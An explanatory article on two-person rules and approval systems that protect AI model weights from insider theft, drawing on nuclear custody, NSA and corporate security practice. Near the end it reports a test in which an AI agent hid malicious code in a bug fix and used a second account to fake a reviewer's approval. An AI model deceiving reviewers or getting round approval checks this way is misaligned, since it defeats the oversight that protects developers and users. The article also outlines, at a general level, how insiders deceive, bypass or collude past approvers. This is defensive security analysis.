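# Two-person rules and multi-party authorization for access to AI model weights

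## Why one person should not be able to reach model weights alone

A two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to carry out a critical act. Armed forces adopted it for nuclear weapons so that no single officer could fire one. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now apply versions of it to their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so the rule is meant to stop any employee, however senior or trusted, from making a copy alone.

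### What a thief gets from a copy

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short description of how to combine them, called the architecture. Training adjusts the weights, often over months and on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved set is a checkpoint. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) described weights as "massive matrices" that companies keep mostly in those data centres, though some researchers still had copies on their laptops at the time. Suppose an engineer at one of these companies wants to copy the final checkpoint of its best model and take it home.

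A copied checkpoint is identical to the original and runs just as well on suitable hardware. Copying leaves the original in place, so colleagues will not find anything missing. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief then needs only two more things: enough computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which is harder to keep secret and which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model of that period at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are long out of date, but the gap between training and running costs explains why someone would steal weights instead of training a model.

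The thief also escapes the developer's control. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Thiergart pointed out that a thief can also remove the safety training, the later rounds of training that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

A company cannot take back a stolen copy of its model weights. Unlike a leaked password, which the company can change, a stolen checkpoint keeps working whatever the company does, and its holder can make more copies. By 2024 RAND had counted one case, and arguably a second, of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta and Mistral. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but its abilities stay the same, so if it could help someone build a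 weapon when it was stolen, it still can years later.

The weights of leading models take up terabytes, which in RAND's view makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A company can take advantage of this with an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave the environment that holds the weights. If the engineer's checkpoint is two terabytes and the cap is one megabyte per second, copying it out takes about 23 days, which gives colleagues time to notice if they are monitoring transfers.

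### The insider

The engineer is an insider, a person whose job gives them some legitimate access to an organisation's systems or premises. Guards, firewalls and passwords are meant to keep strangers out, but she routinely passes them to do her job. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much else, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

Linwei Ding's case shows how an insider theft can happen, although he took documents and not weights. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the company's AI data centres. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024), prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over almost a year. He allegedly evaded Google's data-loss software by copying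 the data into the Notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. A San Francisco jury convicted him on 29 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). He was found guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, which concerned thousands of pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

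A colleague who had to approve each bulk export might have asked Ding why he was turning source files into notes. But a two-person rule suits weights better than it would have suited his documents, because engineers have to read design documents to do their jobs and can remember much of what they read. Hardly anyone needs to read the raw numbers in a checkpoint, and RAND observed that most work with weights can go through an interface that resists copying.

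In a more recent case, less directly related to weights, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with planting a listening device behind a television in a conference room that executives used. He entered no plea at his first court appearance, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers quickly called for tighter controls on what AI companies' employees can access. An approval rule for weights governs only access to the checkpoint, so preventing eavesdropping elsewhere in the building falls to other controls.

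Letting fewer people access the weights is simpler than requiring a second person. Some of RAND's interviewees thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell sharply, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Even that cut would leave perhaps twenty people who could each act alone. Controls aimed at insiders also help against outsiders, since a hacker who logs in with an employee's stolen credentials has the same access as that employee.

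RAND defines five Security Levels for protecting model weights, based on the attackers that a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 protects against amateurs, and SL2 against professionals who make moderate or untargeted efforts. SL3 adds protection against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and is the first level to include multi-party approval. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system that stops at SL2. SL4 protects against most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top countries can mount more than a hundred times a year. SL5 protects against most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and in 2024 RAND judged it out of reach. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most leading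 developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well behind.

### Two keys, and some arrangements that resemble them

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed separation of privilege among eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because different people can keep the keys. Once the keys are apart, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information. They credited the point to R. Needham, who had made it in 1973, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples.

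Saltzer and Schroeder also sketched how a computer might do this. An owner who wants a file to change only when two users agree can put it inside a protected subsystem. Only the subsystem's own programs can access the file directly, and other programs can enter the subsystem only at fixed points. A company that guards model weights builds a similar mechanism in its enforcement system, the software and hardware that block access until the required people approve.

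In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that the military cared mostly about keeping computer data secret, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. Businesses had long guarded against both with an accounting practice called separation of duties, in which different people carry out different steps of one transaction. One clerk orders goods, another records the delivery, and a third authorises payment. If a clerk invents a purchase, the accounts won't match the stock in the warehouse.

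That remedy only partly carries over to weights. Stealing a checkpoint by copying it leaves the original in place, so no later step will reveal a discrepancy. Separation of duties can also leave each person alone at their own step, whereas a two-person rule requires two people to take part in the same step. For example, one engineer might write the tool that exports checkpoints, another install it and a third run it, and the third may still be able to copy a checkpoint without anyone else's consent.

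In two-person integrity, the physical form of the rule, two authorised people are present throughout and each can notice a wrong act by the other. Our engineer would sit in a locked room with a colleague watching her screen, and the colleague would have to know enough to recognise an export command. In two-party authorization, the computer form, one person (the requester) asks for access or for an action and a second (the approver) must grant it before anything happens. The approver might read her request on a phone in another city, and he sees only what she wrote unless the system also shows him what she does next. Multi-party authorization is the general case, with two or more approvals.

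The name of a rule doesn't reliably show which form is meant. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *dual authorization* as requiring the presence of two people, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures". That is two-person integrity, though the name suggests the computer form. A company could call an approval button on a phone dual authorization and still fall well short of NIST's definition.

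Split knowledge means dividing a secret among several people, whereas the two-person rule requires two people to agree to an action. The company encrypts the checkpoint and gives two employees one part of the key each, so that neither can decrypt the file alone. Many schemes use a k-of-n quorum, in which any k of the n named holders can act together, such as any three of five. However, key holders are not required to check what the key will be used for, and once they combine their parts, whoever controls the machine where they did so may have the whole key.

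If access is only audited afterward, an engineer can copy the weights without anyone's consent, and a reviewer might not read the log until the following week. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this approach as "compromise recording." Their example of when it is good enough is an army that learns the enemy has its plan and can draw up another. A company can't make a stolen checkpoint useless in this way, though the log may help it find the thief and may deter others.

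### Three ways past the second person

Even if the company has a two-party rule for every export of weights, the engineer can still get the checkpoint by deceiving the second person, bypassing them or colluding with them.

In deception, the approver makes a real decision based on false information. The engineer asks for access to debug a fault in the model, the approver believes her, and she copies the weights file once she has access. She may need forged test results and an invented deadline, or one vague line may be enough if the approver is in the habit of clicking yes. Because the approver remains honest, she runs the risk that he will later tell investigators what she told him. Deception also exposes a weakness in Saltzer and Schroeder's claim for two keys, since the second key protects against a single lie only if its holder can check the request against something other than the requester's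 own account.

A bypass is a route to the weights that avoids the check for a second person. RAND's catalogue of 38 attack methods lists three ways around the main security system: wrongly configured or implemented policies, extra copies with weaker protection, and alternative ways of gaining access. The engineer might find the checkpoint in a forgotten test directory, have administrator rights on the storage servers, or know the emergency procedure for when the approval service is down. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation addresses bypasses by requiring the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Developers can add attestation, a hardware-signed cryptographic proof of what software a machine is running, to keep weights off machines where someone has altered the controls.

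Using a stolen approval also counts as bypass. If the engineer approves her own request with a colleague's security key, the system detects a second key, but no one else has considered the request, so a more careful approver would have made no difference.

Collusion means that two or more authorised people knowingly cooperate to break the rule. Money is the obvious motive, but RAND's catalogue also includes extortion and planting candidates in jobs. An approver who acts under threat is still colluding, because he knows what he is approving. The enforcement system will grant the pair access, since every approval it requires is present and genuine. The rule does make the attempt riskier, because before an engineer can obtain anything, she has to reveal her plan to someone who may report her.

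Clark and Wilson accepted that separation of duties fails against collusion, and they suggested choosing the people for a task at random so that conspirators cannot count on working together. If the company draws each approver from a pool of twenty and the engineer has recruited one of them, each request has a one in twenty chance of going to her accomplice. This protection holds only if she cannot keep withdrawing and refiling the request until her accomplice is drawn.

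Whether an insider deceived a colleague or colluded with them can depend on what the colleague knew. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that in December 2023 another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a company building, making it look as if he was at work there while he was in China. If the colleague thought this was a harmless favour, Ding deceived them, but if they knew its purpose, the two colluded. A briefing on why badges matter might have prevented the deception, but a colluding colleague would have learned nothing new from it.

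## How the two-person rule works for nuclear weapons

The United States publishes much of what it requires of the people who handle its nuclear weapons, so outsiders can see what the second person is supposed to do. The Department of Energy builds, repairs and dismantles the weapons, and the Department of Defense has custody of them while they are in service. Both departments call the rule the two-person concept, and both mean two-person integrity, in which two people in the same place watch the same work. An official said in *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, a Department of Defense press release about the latest revision, that the four standards behind the department's rules had not changed in substance since 1960.

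### Who counts as a second person

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Both must understand the safety and security requirements that apply to the task and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised procedure in it.

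The Department of Energy's August 2026 order, *Nuclear Explosive Safety*, sets five conditions for each member of a team. Members must be certified under a screening scheme called the Human Reliability Program, have authorised access to the area, have technical knowledge of the task, and know the relevant safety and security requirements. They must also be "in a position to detect incorrect or unauthorized acts" and to respond to them. An expert who isn't watching the work doesn't qualify, nor does an observer who can't tell a correct step from a wrong one. Someone in another city who approves an engineer's request for model weights on a phone would fail the last condition, however much they knew.

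Two qualified people may not be allowed to form a team. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) barred pairing two people who both had only interim certification. It also barred pairing a guard controlling the entrance with someone inside, presumably because a guard at the door can't watch the work. An unqualified visitor could enter to do a specific task only if a full two-person team escorted them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since replaced the 2013 instruction.

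Screening covers anyone who handles weapons, has access to them or controls other people's access, and the military evaluates these people continuously. Screening reduces the chance that either member of a team will want to do something wrong, which matters because two people who both want to won't stop each other. The departments don't claim that screening and the two-person rule together are certain to work. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines "prevent" in its glossary as minimising the possibility of an event, and adds that the word "does not imply absolute assurance".

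### Places closed to anyone alone

A no-lone zone is the U.S. Air Force's term for an area where at least two authorised people must be present. Under the 2013 instruction, a violation occurred as soon as a lone person in the zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or a critical component, even if they touched nothing. Someone could still use a lavatory inside the zone out of the others' sight if it gave no access to the weapon and the team knew where they were and why.

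Few computer systems use such a strict test. A company that applied it to model weights would have to report every period when an administrator could have read a checkpoint alone, even if the logs showed that nobody had.

The Department of Energy has two grades of coverage. In zone coverage, a team that meets the five conditions is in the area. Person-to-person coverage is for configurations that are especially vulnerable to a mistake or a deliberate act, such as a weapon with its conventional high explosive exposed. Nobody may come within about six feet of such a configuration alone. During work on it, both team members must observe every operation and are responsible for its safety. Someone reads each step of the procedure aloud, and the workers carry it out and record its completion. If the two workers can't step away from the weapon during the reading, a third person must read.

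The department relaxes these requirements when hardware provides some of the protection. It requires only zone coverage if a closed container stops a lone person from reaching the explosive, and no team in the room if the weapon is behind a dual-lock system.

Air Force teams put numbered or specially marked seals on switches, covers and panels, so that a broken seal reveals tampering that happened when no one was watching. The 2013 instruction required one person to store certain seals and another to install them, because someone who did both jobs could break a seal and replace it.

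Emergencies are a weak point because an insider might invent one. The Department of Defense permits departures from its safety rules in an emergency, but even then nobody may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. The Air Force's 2013 instruction allowed departures from the two-person concept if the weapon system's own safety rules authorised them, or in an emergency that immediately threatened people's safety or a weapon's security. War exercises didn't count as emergencies. A company could design a similar emergency procedure for its approval system, letting engineers restart a failed service alone but still not letting them copy the weights.

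### How hardware backs up a launch crew

Two officers at a time staff each underground launch centre for the Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile. They keep the launch keys and the sealed codes for checking a launch order (authenticators) in a steel safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) explains that launching from an American silo requires two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, even after overpowering the other officer.

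The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires both officers on a launch crew to authenticate an order before either starts a launch command. One of them may sleep on duty, but both must be awake whenever the risk rises, such as when the authenticator container is unlocked, a seal's integrity is in doubt, a blast door is unsecured or, with narrow exceptions, anyone outside the crew is present.

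If two officers conspired to launch, other crews could still stop them. At least two launch centres in a squadron must normally be able to monitor each missile and to inhibit it, meaning to cancel a launch command. A launch command from only one centre starts a timer, which the U.S. Air Force sets to at least 30 minutes so that other crews have time to notice the command and cancel it. If only one centre can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, it normally loses the ability to launch them. Its crew must remove the launch codes from the control panel, except at advanced states of readiness, or technicians must make the missiles safe by hand.

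An egress limit gives a company a similar delay. Two employees who agree to steal a checkpoint can satisfy a two-party rule, but if copying it out of the company's network takes three weeks, a separate team has time to stop them. That team needs to be able to monitor the transfer independently and halt it without the pair's consent.

Coded locks also require the people at a weapon to get a code from someone else before they can use it. A permissive action link is a device in a warhead that keeps its arming circuits disabled until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these links in the early 1960s, partly out of concern about its weapons at allied bases in Europe. The Department of Defense says they are meant to delay unauthorised acts while allowing authorised use. Some warheads can also disable their own critical parts if they detect tampering. Minuteman missiles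 use a related arrangement, the positive enable system, which requires specific codes before launch.

A coded lock works only if the code is secret. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros. A decade later, the Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Under current rules, the codes must be protected as carefully as the weapons. No person or courier team may hold a combination of codes and devices that reveals what they would need to enable or launch a weapon. Anyone who has seen the current codes needs an escort to enter a launch centre or silo that contains those codes.

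### When knowledge disqualifies

The Department of Defense bars people with access to Sigma 14, a Department of Energy category of secret information, from any two-person team that could give them access to a nuclear weapon. This is an exception, because under most of these two-person rules, more knowledge makes someone a better second person.

The military's glossary defines Sigma 14 as sensitive information, "including bypass scenarios", about how vulnerable nuclear weapons are to a deliberate unauthorised detonation. The Department of Energy's definition, in *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026), also covers denial of authorised use, which means stopping a weapon from working when the President has ordered its use. A separate category, Sigma 15, covers the design and function of the control systems. The ban covers only Sigma 14, so a technician may serve on a team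 if she knows how a lock works, but not if she has been briefed on how to defeat it.

The ban goes back at least to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), which gave the services six months to comply. Neither department explains the ban in these texts. The closest to an explanation is in the U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019), which concerns similar material. The Air Force commissions studies of how someone, with or without authorised access, could bypass a weapon system's safety and security features. Anyone with access to the results can never again serve on a two-person team that controls, operates or maintains an assembled nuclear weapon system. The instruction gives "the nature of the material" as the reason.

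A second person protects a weapon only by recognising a wrong act in time to stop it. Someone who has studied the bypasses could pick one that looks like routine maintenance or takes a few seconds, and a partner who hasn't read the study wouldn't know what to look for. The exclusion therefore separates the people who know the bypasses from those with hands-on access, so anyone planning to use a bypass must first recruit or deceive someone from the other group.

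The exclusion means that the people who best understand an attack can't stand beside the weapon and watch for one. The U.S. Air Force tells its commands to limit access to the studies, partly to avoid restricting too many careers. Wing commanders who need to know about the threats can receive a summary. Before people see any of the material, they learn of the restriction and either sign a letter accepting it or decline without penalty. The Air Force then marks the personnel records of service members who sign, and checks its list of restricted people twice a year.

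These safeguards depend on few people knowing how to bypass them and on the government being able to list those people. Both conditions would be much harder to maintain if an AI model could work out bypasses for anyone who asked.

### When the rule failed

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The missiles were going to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement, and all of them should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried real ones. The crews that took the missiles out of storage, moved them and loaded them all failed to check them properly, and the bomber's navigator inspected only the side with the dummies. The aircraft stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana the next day and sat there for hours before a ground crew noticed the real warheads. For about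 36 hours, nobody knew they were missing.

Far more than two people handled the missiles at Minot, and none of them was malicious. They thought the warheads were dummies because each crew assumed an earlier one had checked, so they didn't apply the safeguards for real warheads. In 2008 a Defense Science Board task force under Larry Welch, a retired general, traced the error to a long decline in attention to the nuclear mission. An approval rule for model weights has the same gap if it covers only files the company has labelled as weights and an engineer has left an unlabelled copy somewhere else.

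In 2013 the Associated Press reported that the Air Force had punished launch officers over two incidents that year in which a crew left the blast door open while one officer slept. Both officers have to be awake when the door is unsecured. Both times, the required two people were on duty, but only one was awake to notice an intruder or a wrong act.

A larger failure came to light at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in January 2014. Investigators looking into drug use found that launch officers had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test, sometimes by text message. By the end of the month, the Air Force had implicated 92 officers, nearly half of the launch officers at the base, in cheating or keeping quiet about it. Air Force leaders partly blamed a culture in which commanders expected perfect scores.

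All the officers involved in the cheating scandal had passed the reliability screening, and dozens of them kept a secret that any one could have reported. They were also one another's partners in the launch centres. Clark and Wilson's remedy for collusion is to choose partners at random, which works well when one colleague in twenty is willing to break a rule. If nearly half are willing, someone who wants to collude will be paired with a willing partner almost half the time. Cheating on a test is far less serious than tampering with a missile, however, and the Air Force said that the scandal had not compromised the safety of the weapons.

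Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in "The Problem of Redundancy Problem" (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once, as the false belief did at Minot. An extra guard may also be the insider. The second is social shirking, in which each person takes less care because someone else is also responsible. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels safer takes more risks.

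Suppose each member of a two-person team misses one wrong act in ten. If their lapses are independent, both miss the same act one time in a hundred. If they always fail for the same reason, such as a misleading label or a shared habit, both miss it one time in ten, and the second person adds no protection. The pair can even do worse than one person working alone if each checks less carefully because the other is there.

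The objection about extra insiders applies less to a two-person rule than to a larger guard force. If twenty people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 1 in 50. One is enough for misuse if anyone can act alone. Under a two-person rule, misuse takes at least two corrupt people, and the chance of that is about 1 in 5,000. But this again assumes that whether one person is corrupt doesn't affect whether another is, and corrupt people can recruit each other. In 1984, for example, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her dead.

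Another reply comes from researchers who studied organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts observed flight operations on American aircraft carriers in the 1980s and found that overlapping checks worked well because crews trained constantly and even junior sailors could halt a landing. Sagan's examples show that such habits can decay, but neither side's cases establish how often they do. The nuclear rules discourage shirking by holding both partners responsible for the operation and having someone read each step aloud. Before certain missile tests, the U.S. Air Force also requires a final inspection by two people who were not on the team that prepared the missile, which makes it less likely that both teams will make the same mistake.

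### From warheads to keys and computers

Governments also apply two-person rules to cryptographic keys, since whoever holds a key can read everything it protects. American rules call for two-person integrity when handling and storing top-secret keys. The nuclear and cryptographic rules overlap in the launch centres, where some code documents belong to a series that the U.S. Air Force describes as "Two-Man Control Split Knowledge". Commercial rules similarly require companies that issue certificates proving a website's identity to involve at least two trusted employees whenever they back up or restore their signing keys.

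A stolen key does less lasting harm than stolen model weights, because the owner can revoke the key and issue another. That limits the damage to whatever the thief could read or forge before the key was revoked.

The rule spread to ordinary system administration after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), copied many classified documents and gave them to journalists in 2013. That June the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress it was introducing a two-person rule for administrators. He later said the rule would cover entering server rooms and transferring data to removable media. Ashton Carter, the deputy defence secretary who had signed the directive containing the Sigma 14 ban that April, compared the measures with those for nuclear weapons. In August Alexander said the agency would also replace about 90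 per cent of its roughly 1,000 system administrators with automation.

The NSA had trouble carrying this out. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2016 that the agency had not consistently locked its server racks or effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. In 2018, five years after the worst leak in the NSA's history, its own inspector general reported that it still had not properly implemented two-person access controls in its data centres and equipment rooms. The NSA had a large budget and strict personnel screening, so an AI company that announces such a rule may well have the same trouble.

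A two-person rule also depends on each person keeping their credentials from the other. In 2014 the NSA told Congress that a civilian colleague of Snowden's had typed his own password at Snowden's computer, where Snowden captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the agency's account is right, a rule that only checked for a second password would not have stopped him.

### Where the comparison with model weights breaks down

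A warhead is a single heavy object (the ones that flew from Minot weigh about 130 kilograms each), and anyone who wants to tamper with it has to stand next to it. A six-foot boundary and a watching colleague therefore guard against most ways to do harm. Model weights may be stored on thousands of machines at once, and an engineer can read them from her desk. Some security proposals for AI developers recommend posting two people in a data centre, which guards against someone removing a drive but not against a command sent over the network.

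The nuclear rules can tolerate some failures of the second person because there are later chances to correct them. People usually notice when a warhead is missing, though Minot shows that they may be slow to do so. The ground crew at Barksdale found the warheads because they were physically there, and the Air Force recovered all six. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires measures to help recapture lost or stolen weapons, and a thief who gets away with a warhead may still face its coded lock. Nearly all the protection for model weights has to work before a copy leaves, because stealing a copy leaves no gap in an inventory and a decrypted checkpoint has no lock of its own.

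Few people need to touch a warhead on a given day, and those who do follow a written procedure that their partner also knows, so it is practical to have someone read every step aloud. By contrast, the servers that run an AI model load its weights all day, and researchers constantly save, move and test checkpoints, often with new code that no colleague has seen. If every one of these operations needed a second person, work would stop, or people would start approving requests without reading them. A developer therefore has to let approved software use the weights without approval each time, and require a second person only on the rarer occasions when someone wants to read the weights directly, copy them elsewhere or change the software that protects them.

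## How an approval system for weight access works, from request to expiry

An AI developer's approval system uses software to block an engineer's access to the weights until a colleague agrees to it. In nuclear custody, by contrast, both people are physically next to the weapon.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed an approval system in July 2023, before it had finished building its own. Its *Frontier Model Security* called for "two-party control" over every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most capable models. Nobody would have persistent access to critical systems. An employee who needed access would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic wrote that large technology companies already worked this way and that AI start-ups could too.

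Anthropic described its approval system in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who wants to access the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorization when making the request. The permission then expires automatically. The description is only a few sentences long, but Google and others have published more detail about similar systems.

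### One request, step by step

Suppose our engineer wants to examine a checkpoint that began giving wrong answers after a hardware fault. She first logs in with her security key, a small device that responds only to the website it was registered with, so a fake login page can't use it. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), by February 2026 only approved company devices could log in to systems containing weights, and sensitive systems rejected operations from outside approved network locations. The enforcement system can therefore record the account, device and network behind her request, but it can't determine whether she is the person holding the key, whether someone is threatening her, or whether malware on her laptop is sending the commands.

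Next she writes her justification. Anthropic's description doesn't specify a form for it, but the form determines how much of it software can check. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, recommends a structured justification, meaning a reference to a bug, ticket or customer case. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details and cites a case number, software can check that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. A developer could likewise check that the engineer's ticket exists, concerns this checkpoint and is assigned to her. However, she may have written the ticket herself, and these checks can't establish that the fault is real.

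The request then goes to an approver. The enforcement system checks that the approval comes from a different account, whose owner is allowed to approve the request. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes a tool for Google's cloud that finds the other people eligible for the same role on the same resource and has the requester pick one of them. The tool then issues a signed token that names the requester, reviewer, role, resource and justification, and expires after some hours. The requester can choose a colleague who knows the work, but can also choose the one who asks the fewest questions. Clark and Wilson's random selection would prevent that, though it would send some requests to people who can't judge them.

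The token doesn't show why the approver agreed. Barrett and colleagues warn that the system has little value if people can't say no, and that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit some or all approvals of a given type. For weights, a later referral helps only if the security team can act before the weights have been fully copied.

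An outside attacker may also be able to make both the request and the approval. The requester and approver usually work on the same kind of company-managed computer, so whoever can break into one can probably break into the other. Google addresses this by making the requester confirm risky operations on a separate, hardened phone that displays what she is about to do. This alone wouldn't stop a dishonest engineer, who would confirm her own request, so Barrett and colleagues recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

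Once the approver agrees, the engineer collects temporary credentials. Monzo, a British online bank, built a system like this for the engineers who run its servers (Monzo, 2023). A program called a broker holds long-lived secrets and uses them to create short-lived credentials. One engineer requests credentials, another reviews the request, and the first fetches them. Monzo also posts the requests in Slack, its workplace chat, so that colleagues can see who is using privileged access and why.

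The approver may still not know what he has allowed. If his approval opens an interactive session, the engineer can run any command her permissions allow, including one that copies the checkpoint. Barrett and colleagues point out that a log entry for an opened session reveals little about what someone did in it, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record commands. They recommend replacing open sessions with small, specific operations. The approver would then agree to, say, one diagnostic test on one checkpoint, and the log would record that test. When no suitable operation exists, the engineer can work through a restricted intermediate machine, perhaps with no internet connection and with a colleague approving each command.

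Anthropic considered going further with a pilot in which staff would do everything, including research and training, through programming interfaces and never access raw weights. The pilot was on a February 2026 list of candidate security projects, which is included in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). In April the company chose two other projects.

Finally, the permission expires. Anthropic's 2025 description gives no duration, but by February 2026 the company required privileged cloud accounts to re-authenticate every hour. Expiry stops new access but doesn't undo anything the engineer did while she had it. A program she started may keep reading the checkpoint unless the system also shuts it down. A short window works best alongside an egress limit. At one megabyte per second, someone could move less than 1/500 of a two-terabyte checkpoint in an hour.

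### Why nobody should keep access between requests

An approval rule works only if engineers have no standing access, meaning permission to read the weights that lasts between tasks. An engineer with standing access can skip the request, and the enforcement system will treat her as an ordinary authorised user, so the rule binds only people who choose to follow it. Removing standing access isn't enough without a separate approver, because engineers could then grant themselves temporary access whenever they liked.

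Removing standing access also reduces the time in which a stolen account can be used to reach the weights. Suppose fifty engineers have permanent access. Their accounts then provide a combined 8,400 hours of access a week. If each engineer instead makes two one-hour requests a week, the total falls to 100 hours, or about 1.2 per cent of that. Someone who steals a password outside those hours still has to get a request approved.

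The security team also has less to watch, because it can treat any read of the weights without a matching approval as suspicious without judging whether the read looks unusual. Anthropic gives a similar reason for two-party control, saying it makes monitoring more manageable. Barrett and colleagues add that records of temporary access show which tasks need it most often, so engineers can automate those first.

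Companies find standing access hard to eliminate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide security push, begun in April, that reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the systems where the company keeps weights or customers' data. The post gives no figures, but some accounts evidently still had such access nearly three years after the company proposed that nobody should.

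### Software that reads the weights without asking

Some programs, such as those that serve customers, read the weights without approval. An engineer who can change one of these programs could add a few lines that copy the weights elsewhere. The program would make the copy using its own permission, so she would never have to request access.

Code review requires a second person to approve an engineer's change before it joins the shared code. In 2025 Anthropic described stricter rules for the repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, designated teams own the most critical parts, and every commit (a saved change) must be cryptographically signed.

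Unlike someone approving an access request, a code reviewer can read the exact instructions the machine will follow, but a harmful line may sit among hundreds of useful ones. The approval also has to apply to one exact version, or the author could get a harmless change approved and then add to it. Anthropic said it was using Claude to help review routine changes, especially those to less sensitive files, and to re-check minor updates to approved changes. If Claude's review replaces a human one in those cases, only one person has looked at the final code.

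Automated tests can catch some changes that a reviewer misses. Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests that check whether new infrastructure code breaks a security rule. For example, if two machines aren't supposed to exchange network traffic, a test confirms that they can't.

One attacker with two accounts can also pass a review rule that only counts accounts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested AI models with internet access and without their normal safeguards. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. It hid the code inside a legitimate bug fix and used a second account it controlled to fake an approval, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of that report on the security blog rud.is. A company can make this harder by giving each known employee one account and one hardware key,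 which a public project can't easily do.

Reviewers read source code rather than the compiled programs that machines run, so the engineer could install a program compiled from unreviewed code. To prevent this, a build service can compile only reviewed code and sign each finished program, and the machines that hold the weights can block unsigned programs. Anthropic says it verifies signatures in this way using SLSA, a public framework for securing the steps between source code and finished software.

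Signed builds protect the weights only if no one person controls the build service. Monzo handles this for its broker with reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces an identical program. Two security engineers start from a commit they both trust, compile it independently and compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of the results. If one engineer slips in extra code, the hashes won't match. Monzo had to rewrite some of Amazon's tools for this because they relied on software that was hard to compile identically each time.

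If a scheduled job copies a new checkpoint to a testing cluster every night, no approver will be awake to check each copy. The second person instead has to review the job's code, schedule and destination whenever someone changes them. The job runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program, and anyone who steals that account's credentials gets its access without making a request.

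Barrett and colleagues limit this damage by allowing a job to perform only the operation it needs. In their example, a program updates the settings of a company's web servers. Someone who steals the program's credentials controls every server if it logs in with a full command line, but can do much less if it can only deliver a settings file that a separate system has signed. A developer could similarly restrict the nightly job to copying approved checkpoints to one destination. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which restricts where a hijacked job could send data.

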